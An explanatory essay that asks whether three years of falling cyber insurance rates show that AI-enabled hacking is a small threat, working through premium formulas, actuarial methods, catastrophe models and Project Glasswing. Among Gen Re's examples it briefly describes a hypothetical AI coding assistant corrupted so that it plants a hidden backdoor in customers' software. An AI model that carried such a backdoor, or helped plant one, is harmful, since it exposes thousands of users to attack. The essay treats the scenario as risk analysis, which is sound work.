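# Do Low Cyber Insurance Premiums Show That the Threat Is Small?

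## The argument from falling premiums, and what an insurance price is made of

Cyber insurance pays for the damage that hackers and computer failures do to a business. Under a typical policy, the insurer pays specialists to restore the systems, replaces part of the income lost during the outage, sometimes reimburses a ransom, and covers any resulting lawsuits. Companies buy policies for a year at a time, mostly through brokers, and agree on a new price with the insurer each year. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that sells insurance to insurers), estimates that the world market came to nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026).

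Cyber insurance prices have been falling since 2023. The broker Marsh tracks what customers pay at renewal, and its *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that cyber prices fell 4% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, the twelfth quarterly fall in a row, after falling 5% in the first. The second-quarter falls ranged from 2% in the United States to 14% in the region of India, the Middle East and Africa. Over the same three years, warnings that AI would make hacking easier grew much louder, and some commentators think the falling prices are a reason to take those warnings less seriously.

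### The claim and the threat

Nate Witkin, a researcher at New York University's Stern School of Business, called the 4% fall and the run of twelve a "very valuable signal". He asked why rates keep falling if the risk from AI is accelerating. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him on the blog Marginal Revolution in September 2026, and Society Speaks' *Insurance price sentences to ponder* (2026) then put the post up for public debate. Cowen had been asking people who worry about AI for numbers, preferably from markets, and has made related arguments from the size of the cyber insurance market and from insurers' share prices.

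The threat is AI that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them, which used to take scarce experts a long time. It came to wide notice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Carrier Management (2026), a magazine for insurance executives, Anthropic warned that Mythos could map an organisation's whole computer infrastructure by itself and exploit previously unknown flaws. Anthropic held back the public release and gave access to a closed group of about a dozen organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Insurers worry most about the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, because defenders need that time to install repairs. By October Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan, was saying that AI cyber risk had risen tenfold. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted that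 insurers' rates did not yet reflect the warnings.

Insurance prices are useful evidence because an insurer that charges too little pays for the mistake out of its own capital, while most people with an opinion about AI and hacking lose nothing by being wrong. Insurers also see claims information that outsiders do not, including how the attackers got in, which customers escaped, and what the repairs cost. An insurer that thinks its rivals are charging too little can stop selling, and if enough insurers did so, cover would become scarce and rates would go up. Three years of falling rates therefore mean that well-informed firms kept offering cover for less money, at their own risk. Someone who expects many more AI attacks ought to be able to say what those firms have missed.

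Insurers' recent record strengthens the argument. The American Academy of Actuaries reports that claims on US cyber policies came to between 40% and 50% of premiums from 2022 to 2024, which left insurers comfortable profits even as rates were falling. The market has also become better informed. For its first two decades, according to Woods in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, buyers and brokers sought out the insurer with the lowest standards and the lowest price, so knowing more than one's rivals was of little use. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, changed that and made room for insurers who could price the risk accurately. People in the trade also expected AI to raise premiums. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece from late May, predicted increases as claims grew in number and size, but two months later Marsh reported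 another fall.

However, eleven of Marsh's twelve falls came before Mythos. Only the figure for the second quarter of 2026 can reflect any reaction to it, and many of the policies in that figure must have been under negotiation before or shortly after the announcement. The falls had also been getting smaller beforehand, from 6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5% in the first quarter of 2026, so the further step to 4% is hard to attribute to Mythos. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports a ninth straight fall in rates for commercial insurance of all kinds. The long run of falling cyber rates is evidence about how insurers saw the ordinary growth of cybercrime, including the earlier and weaker uses of AI, but it includes only one quarter of data on the newest systems.

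The argument also has a modest and an ambitious version, and people shift between them. The modest version is that insurers do not expect to pay out much more on next year's policies than on this year's. The ambitious version is that hacking by AI is no great danger. The first supports the second only if the price of insurance rises and falls with the danger, and whether it does depends on what goes into that price.

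### Rates, premiums and the terms of a policy

A *premium* is what a customer pays for cover, usually for one year. The *rate* is the premium per unit of cover, for example per million dollars that the policy could pay out. Witkin's point concerns the rate. The total of all premiums is roughly the rate multiplied by the amount of cover sold, so it can grow while the rate falls. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Insurance Market Expands Even as Global Rates Decline* (2025) describes two studies released on the same day in October 2025, one showing a rapidly growing market and the other a 6% fall in rates. Munich Re expects total premiums to reach about $28 billion by 2030, which means growth of about 13% a year. If rates kept falling by 4% a year, the amount of cover sold would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach that total. Most of that growth could come from companies buying cover for the first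 time, so it need not mean that any single company is in more danger.

Marsh compares prices in each quarter with those in the same quarter a year earlier, so twelve falls in a row mean three years of decline and do not compound as twelve separate cuts. A customer who renewed each June at 5% less would be paying about 14% less after three renewals. The price of equivalent cover may have fallen further, since Marsh also says that insurers in many markets now compete by offering broader cover and lower deductibles.

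Sources differ on when rates began to fall. The American Academy of Actuaries dates the decline to the end of 2022, and Marsh dates it to the third quarter of 2023. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, shows US rates falling for the first time in the last quarter of 2024. These series probably cover different groups of customers, but all of them showed rates falling by 2025.

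A policy's terms determine how much of a loss the insurer bears. Suppose a manufacturer's policy has a *retention* of $250,000 and a *limit* of $5 million. The retention is the first part of any loss, which the manufacturer pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If an attack costs $5.25 million, the insurer pays $5 million. If an attack costs $20 million, the insurer still pays $5 million and the manufacturer bears $15 million. The insurer pays nothing if the loss falls under an *exclusion*, a clause naming losses the policy does not cover.

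Two kinds of specialist set the premium. An *actuary* is a statistician who estimates expected claims, and an *underwriter* decides whether to take a customer on, at what price and on what terms. *The Barriers to Sustainable Risk Transfer in the Cyber-Insurance Market* (Skeoch and Ioannidis, 2023) describes the underwriter's task as a subjective judgement with a trade-off, because a higher rate earns more on each policy but attracts fewer buyers. The quoted price therefore depends on how large the insurer thinks the risk is and how much it wants the business.

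### The price as a formula

One can write the premium like this:

P = m × (C + E + K)

C is the insurer's estimate of the claims it will have to pay on the policy next year. It counts only losses that the policy covers and the customer's defences fail to prevent, up to what the insurer is able to pay. E is the insurer's expenses, such as brokers' commissions, staff and claims handling. K is a charge for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer must keep in reserve in case its estimate is wrong. The factor m reflects competition, and is 1 when the premium exactly covers the costs in the brackets, including K, and below 1 when insurers undercut each other. In the simplest case C = p × s, where p is the chance of a claim during the year and s is the amount the insurer would then pay.

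If the manufacturer has a 2% chance of an attack that uses up its $5 million limit, expected claims are 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000. Adding $60,000 for expenses and $40,000 for uncertainty and capital, both illustrative amounts, gives a premium of $200,000 when m is 1, or $40,000 per million dollars of limit. The *loss ratio*, claims divided by premiums, is 50%, close to the 49% that the American Academy of Actuaries gives for real US policies in 2024. The *combined ratio*, which adds expenses to claims before dividing, is 80%. An insurer loses money on underwriting when this ratio exceeds 100%. The 2% chance is also not far from the actual frequency of claims. NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims on about 4.4 million policies in 2024, a little over one per hundred policies, though most claims were far smaller than $5 million.

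Gen Re, another reinsurer, illustrates the charge K with two urns of 20 marbles each. In one urn a single marble is amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and anyone can work out a fair stake for a bet on it. The other urn is made of frosted glass, so nobody can tell how many of its marbles are amber. Gen Re puts much of the *tail risk* from AI and cyberattacks, the risk of rare and very large losses, in the frosted urn. No formula gives the right K for that urn, so insurers charge more, buy reinsurance and refuse to cover some losses. A new and poorly understood kind of attacker would probably push K up.

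A falling premium does show that insurers have not adopted Dimon's tenfold figure, whatever exactly it measures, for the claims they expect to pay. In this example, if underwriters had come to believe that AI would make covered claims ten times as likely, p would be 20%, expected claims would be $1 million and the premium at full cost would be $1.1 million. An insurer that renewed the policy at 4% off, for $192,000, would expect to lose more than $850,000 on it. No insurer would knowingly lose that much to keep a customer.

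Premiums can still fall while the threat grows moderately. According to Insurance Times, the broker Lockton found cyber premiums down 11% in 2025 while incidents rose 20%, and called it "a rare divergence between underlying risk and insurance pricing". In the example, the premium would fall from $200,000 to $178,000 and, if claims grow as fast as incidents, expected claims would rise from $100,000 to $120,000. The combined ratio would climb from 80% to 101%, eliminating the insurer's margin, but the insurer could sustain that for a year or two. Carlo Ramadoro, who heads Lockton's cyber business, said that pricing was close to "the lower end of sustainability". Other insurers and brokers told S&P Global that prices were still sufficient for the risk. Both statements fit a market whose margins were high and have been shrinking.

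### Five places where the threat and the price can part

Each term in the formula gives the threat a way to grow without the premium growing.

*Beliefs* matter because p is the insurer's estimate. If the manufacturer's true chance of a claim has risen from 2% to 4% and the insurer has not noticed, the premium stays at $200,000 until the claims arrive. After Mythos, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in this kind of insurance, suggested that members may want to revisit their assumptions about how often claims occur, which implies that many had not yet done so. The estimate also covers only a short period. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos*, by CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, frames the insurer's problem as how wrong it could be over a 12-month policy. An underwriter who expects terrible attacks in 2029 therefore has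 no reason to charge for them in 2026.

*Defence* lowers p, the chance of a claim. If attackers try twice as often but better security halves their success rate, the chance of a claim is still 2%. Premiums follow this *residual risk*, the expected loss that remains after defences, and don't include what the customer spends on those defences. Better defence can also make claims smaller. NAIC reports that the number of US cyber claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, while the average ransom payment among the American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77%. NAIC attributes the fall to better controls and better negotiation.

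*Competition* acts on m, and cheap capital acts on K. In the quarter when cyber rates fell 4%, Marsh reported that property rates fell 12%, though nobody supposes that fires and storms had become 12% less likely. Marsh attributes the fall in commercial insurance rates as a whole to abundant capacity, strong insurer profits, surplus capital and cheaper reinsurance. Insurers call a period like this a *soft market*; in a *hard market*, cover is scarce and rates climb. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes cyber insurance as "a paradox", with threats and the cost of claims rising while competition pushes rates down. In the example, m could fall to 0.8 before the combined ratio reached 100%, which would cut the premium by 20% with no change in the estimated threat.

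*Policy wording* decides which losses count towards C. Suppose a quarter of the manufacturer's 2% risk comes from hackers working for foreign governments, and the insurer excludes them. Expected claims drop to $75,000 and the premium to $175,000, so the manufacturer pays 12.5% less while facing the same danger as before. Gen Re describes insurers handling widespread state-backed attacks this way, through the contract rather than the rate. Policies can also provide *silent cover*, which is cover that exists because nothing in the text rules it out. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that cyber losses are creeping into property and casualty policies whose prices never allowed for them. Those losses would not show in cyber premiums however large they became.

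*Limited liability* means that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. It matters when losses are *correlated*, meaning that many customers are hit at once, for example through a flaw in software they all use. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies like the manufacturer's and holds $200 million in premiums and $500 million in capital. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that hits 300 of the customers together, leading to $1.5 billion in claims. The insurer could pay at most $700 million before going bankrupt, and the remaining $800 million would fall on its customers or on any public fund that backs them. To cover the full expected cost of such an attack, the insurer would have to charge $15,000 a policy. Owners who count only the money they could lose themselves would charge $7,000.

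## How insurers estimate cyber losses, and how they change their minds

Half of the manufacturer's $200,000 premium was the insurer's estimate of the claims it would pay. Actuaries base that estimate mostly on claims from earlier years, so a new kind of attack takes time to affect it. The delay depends on how they weigh recent years against older ones and how readily they depart from the records on their own judgement.

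### From past claims to next year's rate

Actuaries start by counting the claims from recent years and adding up what they cost. The totals for the newest years tend to be too low because some claims arrive late. Skeoch and Ioannidis give the example of the hotel chain Marriott, where an attack began in 2014 and nobody noticed it until September 2018. Actuaries correct for late claims by checking how much the totals for older years grew after the same interval and scaling up the newest totals in proportion.

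Insurers next adjust for *trend*, meaning changes between the years in the data and the year the policy will cover. If repair costs are rising by 5% a year, a claim from 2025 counts for about 10% more in a rate for 2027. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) gives an example of the finished calculation from a real policy for small businesses. The insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average cost at $49,800, which makes $99.60 in expected claims. It wanted 35% of the premium left over after expected claims, so it charged $153.

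A small insurer has too few claims of its own to rely on, so actuaries mix its experience with the market's. They call the weight on the insurer's own data its *credibility*, Z:

Z = n / (n + k)

estimate = Z × own claim frequency + (1 − Z) × market claim frequency

Here n is the insurer's data in policy-years (one policy in force for one year), and k is the variance of a single policy's claims divided by the variance of true claim frequency across insurers. The constant k is large when claims are mostly luck and small when some insurers really do have riskier customers than others. If 1% of policies have a claim each year, and insurers' true frequencies typically differ from that by a quarter of a percentage point, k is 0.01 / 0.0025², or 1,600. An insurer with 400 policy-years then has a Z of 0.2. If 2% of its own policies had a claim each year, it would estimate 1.2% for next year. An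 insurer with 6,400 policy-years and the same claim rate would estimate 1.8%.

Suppose claim frequency has been 1% for years, then doubles to 2% in 2026 and stays there. An insurer that has plenty of data uses the average of the last three complete years to set each year's rate.

| Rate for | Years in the average | Estimated frequency | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2023–2025 | 1% | 2% |
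| 2028 | 2024–2026 | 1.33% | 2% |
| 2029 | 2025–2027 | 1.67% | 2% |
| 2030 | 2026–2028 | 2% | 2% |

The estimate for 2027 does not change, because the insurer sets that rate before 2026 ends. If the average claim costs $100,000, the insurer undercharges by $1,000 a policy in 2026 and again in 2027, then by $667 in 2028 and $333 in 2029. The $3,000 total is three times its average yearly payout per policy before the doubling. Someone watching only the rates would see no sign of it until 2028. A small insurer would react even more slowly. With a Z of 0.2 and market figures a year older than its own, it would estimate 1.07% for 2028.

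Insurers could react faster by giving the latest year more weight, but a single year can mislead. An insurer with 200 policies and a true claim frequency of 1% expects two claims a year, but will get four or more by chance about one year in seven. With 1,000 policies, it expects ten claims and will get twenty or more by chance in only about three years in a thousand. So a large insurer would notice within a year if the frequency doubled, but a small one might not, and neither could be sure of a 10% rise. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) describes the same difficulty in testing security products. In most industries, fewer than 0.3% of firms had an incident in a year, and at that rate a trial would need more than 8,600 firms to show that a product that halved attacks had any effect.

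Extrapolating the latest change can overshoot. A straight line fitted to frequencies of 1%, 1% and 2% for 2024 to 2026 predicts 2.8% for 2028, which exceeds the true frequency by slightly more than the three-year average falls short of it. The actuary has to decide whether 2026 was bad luck, a lasting increase or the start of a continuing rise, and can't tell from the claims alone. Insurers can also react faster than a three-year average does. Underwriters see claims as they come in and can quote more at the next renewal, as they did when ransomware caught insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020.

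### How insurers have priced cyber policies in practice

US states require many insurers to file their policies and pricing methods with a regulator. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of these documents, filed in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it set its prices. Many of these insurers said they had no reliable data on cyber losses. Some used published surveys, and one combined a 2011 survey of computer crime with costs from a 2003 business school journal. Several started from competitors' prices and adjusted them using their own judgement. Others borrowed figures from different kinds of insurance, and one took its loss trend from ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money, because those policies had similar limits. Another insurer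 said it could give no weight to its own claims record because it had had no claims for three years.

In his 2022 slides, Romanosky paraphrased the passage about competitors' rates as "We're using someone else's guess." The insurance professionals his team spoke to considered using competitors' rates normal and appropriate, and it follows from the credibility formula when an insurer's Z is near zero. But it works only if someone in the market has good data, and it isn't clear that anyone did in those years.

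Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried to recover insurers' beliefs from their prices. They took 26 pricing schemes filed in California between 2008 and 2018 and calculated 6,828 prices for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue. Their method uses the way the price changes with the limit. One insurer charged 13% more for a $2 million limit than for a $1 million limit, so it must have thought losses above $1 million fairly unlikely. They assumed that

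price = expected value of min(max(X − D, 0), L)

where X is the retailer's loss in a year, D the deductible and L the limit. The formula leaves out expenses and profit, which makes the estimated losses too high. A computer then searched six families of probability curves for the one that best reproduced each insurer's prices. The family that did best overall still missed by 22% on average.

Insurers disagreed widely on the base price of liability cover, which ranged from $1,196 to $21,084 with an average of $7,211, although some of that spread must come from differences between the policies. Few insurers seem to have revised their pricing schemes. Only three had filed new prices for the same policy, and one of them waited nine years before cutting its price by more than 40%.

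Averaging the 26 curves gave the retailer an expected liability loss of $428,000 a year, about sixty times the average base price. Summing the probabilities that Woods and colleagues report shows that losses below $10 million contribute only about $30,000 of that. One insurer's scheme accounted for 99% of the chance of a loss above $100 million, and including it more than doubled the expected loss. An insurer with a $1 million limit pays the same on a $5 million loss as on a $5 billion one, so its prices contain almost no information about which is more likely. Falling premiums are therefore weak evidence about very large attacks, even if every insurer has priced its own share of the risk correctly.

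Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers also struggle to tell safe customers from unsafe ones. Insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire, which shows that the company has multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but often not whether it has set it up properly. Brokers and customers resist anything more intrusive, so most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry. The filings mostly support this, although 39 of the 69 pricing schemes that Romanosky and colleagues studied included some questions about security. Woods and colleagues found that revenue could change a price a hundredfold, while many of the adjustments left to the underwriter's discretion multiplied it by only 0.75 to 1.25.

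All these filings are at least eight years old, so an insurer that had no claims in 2015 may have hundreds now. According to Lockton's *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*, underwriters now look more closely at customers' security controls and use of AI. Lockton's median cyber rate fell by only 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected rates to stay flat or rise by up to 5% the next quarter. Its customers' rates were apparently close to levelling off while Marsh was still reporting falls of 4% and 5%.

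However, insurers could not tell from a rise in claims how much AI had contributed. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was used. An insurer whose claims have doubled may have to guess whether the cause is a new technology that will keep improving or a new gang that the police might arrest.

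### Attacks that no record contains

The methods so far need past claims, and the attacks that worry people most have not happened yet. Insurers estimate the losses from such attacks with *catastrophe models*, which were first used to insure against hurricanes and earthquakes. The modeller lists possible disasters, such as a week-long failure of a large cloud provider, and gives each one a yearly probability. The model works out which customers depend on that provider and what each would claim. A computer then simulates many thousands of years to calculate the average yearly loss and the size of loss to expect, say, once in 200 years. The probabilities for unprecedented cyberattacks come from experts' opinions, whereas those for hurricanes come from long weather records.

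Gen Re describes an insurer with 10,000 policies, each costing $15,000 and covering up to $2 million. About 2% of its customers have an ordinary incident each year at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million from premiums of $150 million. In the example, 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone corrupts it so that it adds a hidden way for hackers to get into their software. If hackers used it against all 4,000 at once, claims could reach $8 billion. In Gen Re's view, insurers have no records from which to work out the odds of this.

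A modeller still has to enter a probability, and the result depends heavily on it. At one chance in a thousand a year, the corrupted assistant adds $8 million to expected claims, or $800 a policy, which the insurer could absorb. At one in a hundred, it adds $80 million, more than all the ordinary claims combined. The chance of going twenty years without such an attack is 98% in the first case and 82% in the second, so twenty quiet years would barely help the modeller choose between them.

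The California prices suggest how far insurers can disagree about extreme losses. Woods and colleagues fitted families of loss curves to insurers' prices. Among insurers whose prices best fitted a family in which huge losses are very rare, the retailer's expected loss averaged about $51,000 a year. For the insurer whose prices best fitted the family with the most extreme losses, it was $6.3 million. These figures come from ordinary pricing schemes, where there are at least some prices to fit a curve to. Modellers of unprecedented attacks have less to go on, and I expect them to differ at least as much.

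After the announcement of Mythos, actuaries had to decide whether to change such numbers. Weiss set out the evidence in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, an article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos on expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025, and it succeeded at 73% of them. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three attempts out of ten, which no earlier model had done. But the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, and some security experts thought that existing models could already find many of the same flaws. Weiss suggested that actuaries revisit their claim frequencies, and also their catastrophe models, especially where many customers depend on one supplier, such as Amazon's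 or Microsoft's cloud. He did not propose a figure, and he could not have derived one from the test results alone, because turning a 73% success rate in a laboratory into claims per thousand policies requires knowing who will have such a model, whom they will attack and how quickly the victims will repair their systems.

### Low premiums as a reply to the warnings

Premiums reflect what insurers believe, so they are awkward evidence in an argument about AI. Suppose an essay on AI hacking convinced every cyber actuary. Premiums would rise over the following months, although no hacker would have become more capable. Now suppose the essay doesn't convince the actuaries, and a sceptic cites low premiums as evidence that it is wrong. That evidence is partly just the essay's failure to persuade insurers. The argument is circular to the extent that insurers formed their opinion from the same news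 as everybody else. A reader could examine the reasons for that opinion directly, and the premium would add little to them.

The best reply is that insurers know things other readers of the essay do not, and lose money when they are wrong. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes them as among the few who can see, through claims, how security measures affect what happens to a company. Insurers can also buy scans of their customers' systems. Black Kite, which rates companies' security from the outside, monitors about 330,000 companies and sells its ratings to insurers and brokers. If AI had already doubled the number of successful attacks on insured companies, the larger insurers would probably have noticed within a year.

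Insurers must also have seen the warnings. In August 2026, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported on a letter whose signatories predicted that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complicated within months. The letter came too late to affect Marsh's second-quarter figures, so rates at the end of 2026 will better show whether insurers took it seriously.

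Insurers' private information is patchier than the reply suggests. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers often cannot learn from their own claims which security measures a victim had in place, because the lawyers who oversee the investigation may not want that written down where a court could see it. Scans can also mislead. Black Kite found that 21% of the companies it monitors had at least one system using encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, but its research chief said that much of this probably came from the companies' cloud providers (Hinton, 2026, *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*).

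Insurers' opinions are also not independent. Woods and colleagues warn that tight professional networks can lead to group-think, and an insurer that copies a competitor's rate also copies any mistakes in it. If n insurers make errors with a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent insurers. With twenty insurers and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Even if the whole market agrees on a low price, that may therefore be little better evidence than the opinions of a couple of well-informed firms.

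The strength of the reply depends on whether the sceptic is making a claim about recent attacks or future ones. Claims data are good evidence about the attacks of the past year or two, but much poorer evidence about what attackers will do with systems that only a few organisations have used so far. On that question, actuaries are mostly weighing the same arguments as everyone else.

### One year at a time

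Because a cyber policy lasts only a year, even an actuary who fully accepted the warnings might have no reason to raise next year's rate. Suppose an insurer expects 1% of its customers to make a claim in 2027 and 5% in every year from 2028 to 2031. Its price for a one-year policy starting in January 2027 depends only on the 1%. If it had to sell a five-year policy at a fixed price, it would use the average, 4.2%.

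Stock prices reflect expectations further into the future, because a share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Skeoch and Ioannidis add that investors trade shares continually, whereas insurers and customers agree on a price at renewal and usually cannot transfer the policy. A security researcher who thinks a company's shares are overpriced can bet against them, but one who thinks cyber insurance is too cheap can do little except buy a policy for their own business.

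Waiting to raise prices can cost an insurer money, because the danger may increase in the middle of a policy, but the cost is modest if the insurer notices quickly. Suppose the manufacturer's chance of a $5 million claim suddenly doubles from 2% to 4%, and the insurer raises its price at each customer's next renewal. Policies have on average half a year left to run, so the insurer's extra expected claims are about $50,000 a policy. The premium already includes $40,000 for uncertainty and capital. An insurer can reasonably decide to keep its price competitive and deal with an increase of that size when it comes. This plan would work much less well for an attack that hit thousands of customers on the same day, because the insurer would have no time to reprice.

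Some losses also begin years before anyone notices them. Hackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. Hinton observes that insurers price twelve months of risk, while the stolen data remains at risk for much longer.

Recent discoveries about encryption are an example of information that insurers could not have priced. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly but waited some time before telling the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which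 rest on different mathematics.

Until that week an insurer without inside knowledge had no way to allow for the weaknesses. It still cannot tell which customers are exposed, beyond checking who has adopted the newer standards. Pricing this kind of risk was already a problem. A month earlier John Buselli, who works on quantum safety at IBM, told a cyber insurance conference that nobody had shown him how to price the risk that quantum computers pose to encryption. *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Buselli doesn't expect a catastrophe, but thinks one would hit payment networks rather than a single company.

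Insurers may well not change their rates even now. If the companies are right that there is no immediate threat, the weaknesses may produce no claims on policies that start in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of that year. Many policyholders will probably take longer, but their insurers can reprice the policies at renewal.

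## How defence lowers premiums while the threat grows

Premiums follow the risk that remains after companies defend themselves. If companies strengthen their defences quickly enough, an insurer can therefore be right to charge less each year even as attackers become more capable.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) credits the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker with first distinguishing, in 1972, three ways of dealing with a possible loss. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, as when a company requires a second proof of identity at every login. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller, as when good backups let a factory restart in two days instead of ten. (Businesses usually use the term differently, to mean going without a policy.) *Market insurance* moves part of the loss to an insurer in return for a premium. Self-protection and self-insurance both reduce the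 claims an insurer expects, and the customer pays for them.

The manufacturer's $200,000 premium includes $100,000 for expected claims. Suppose AI triples its chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 6% a year, which raises its expected loss to $300,000. The manufacturer then spends $120,000 a year on new defences that stop 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its chance of a loss falls to 1.8% and its expected loss to $90,000. The claims part of the premium is now 10% lower than before AI, and the whole premium is 5% lower if the other charges stay the same. But the threat costs the manufacturer $210,000 a year in expected losses and new defences, up from $100,000.

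The manufacturer could also reach $90,000 by leaving the chance of a successful attack at 6% and cutting the damage from each one to $1.5 million. It would then suffer three times as many successful attacks as before and still pay a lower premium.

When the threat grows by a factor of g, defences have to stop a fraction 1 − 1/g of the attacks to keep expected claims level. That means two-thirds of them if the threat triples and 90% if it grows tenfold. Stopping 90% may cost less than it sounds. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, mention a simple formula in which each extra dollar of defence removes the same proportion of whatever risk is left. Fitted to the manufacturer, whose first $120,000 removes 70%, it becomes:

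remaining expected loss = T × e^(−x / 99,700)

where T is the yearly expected loss without new defences and x is the yearly spending on them. To keep the total of spending and losses as low as possible, the manufacturer should go on spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of losses. With this formula, that happens when the remaining expected loss is about $100,000, whatever T was.

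| Threat | Expected loss without new defences | Cheapest spending on new defences | Remaining expected loss | Yearly cost of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tripled | $300,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 | $210,000 |
| Ten times as large | $1,000,000 | $230,000 | $100,000 | $330,000 |

An insurer would expect the same claims in all three rows, so nobody could infer the size of the threat from its premium. Real defences don't work as neatly as the formula implies. However much the manufacturer spends, it cannot remove a flaw that only its software supplier can repair, and the risk from such flaws grows with the threat.

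### Pricing repairs in advance

An insurer that sells a policy in January has to estimate how good the customer's defences will be the following autumn. If it expects the manufacturer's new defences to work from the first day, it allows $90,000 for claims. If they arrive six months late, the expected loss is $300,000 a year for the first half of the policy and $90,000 a year for the second, or $195,000 in total. A low premium may therefore reflect the insurer's confidence in defences that are not yet in place.

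Some insurers seem confident. Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer and reinsurer Everest, told a conference in June 2026 that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI" and argued that defenders have the advantage (Sclafane 2026, *Mythos Myths*). Weiss also notes a growing view among experts that AI may help defenders more than attackers. CyberCube expects AI to improve defences enough to offset some of the new danger, but says it is unclear how much.

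Project Glasswing gives some evidence on that question. It was meant to let selected defenders repair their software before attackers had a model comparable to Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

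Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 genuine and distinct flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries and marked 15 as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

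The project has fixed more than the 217 flaws counted on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard tracks open-source flaws, while many partners repair their own products, and Anthropic says that some maintainers publish repairs without announcing them. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs to a single version of Firefox. But outsiders cannot check most of the partners' work. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

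A software fix protects customers only after they install it. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 1,300 security leaders in which 54% admitted that their organisations knowingly leave serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. At companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, the figure was 66%. Chainguard, which commissioned the survey, sells software components with fewer flaws, so it stood to benefit from a high figure. Delaying installation is riskier once a fix is public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

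If defenders found 90% of the flaws before attackers did, suppliers repaired 60% of those, and customers installed half the repairs in time, these steps would remove only 27% of the danger from software flaws, well short of the two-thirds needed to offset a tripling. Anthropic therefore advises companies to also rely on measures that work whether or not a particular repair arrives, such as strict login checks and detailed records of activity on their networks.

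Attackers had so far exploited only 2 of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, according to another count by Garrity reported in The Hacker News. The repairs may have come in time, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to criminals. Either would keep claims low, so an insurer hardly needs to know which is true to set next year's rate.

### Warnings that change the outcome

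A warning about AI hacking can raise or lower premiums. If it convinces only the actuaries, who then allow for $300,000 of claims, the manufacturer's premium doubles to $400,000. If it also convinces the manufacturer to buy the new defences, the premium falls to $190,000. A warning that everyone took seriously could therefore lead to low premiums and few attacks, and look like a false alarm.

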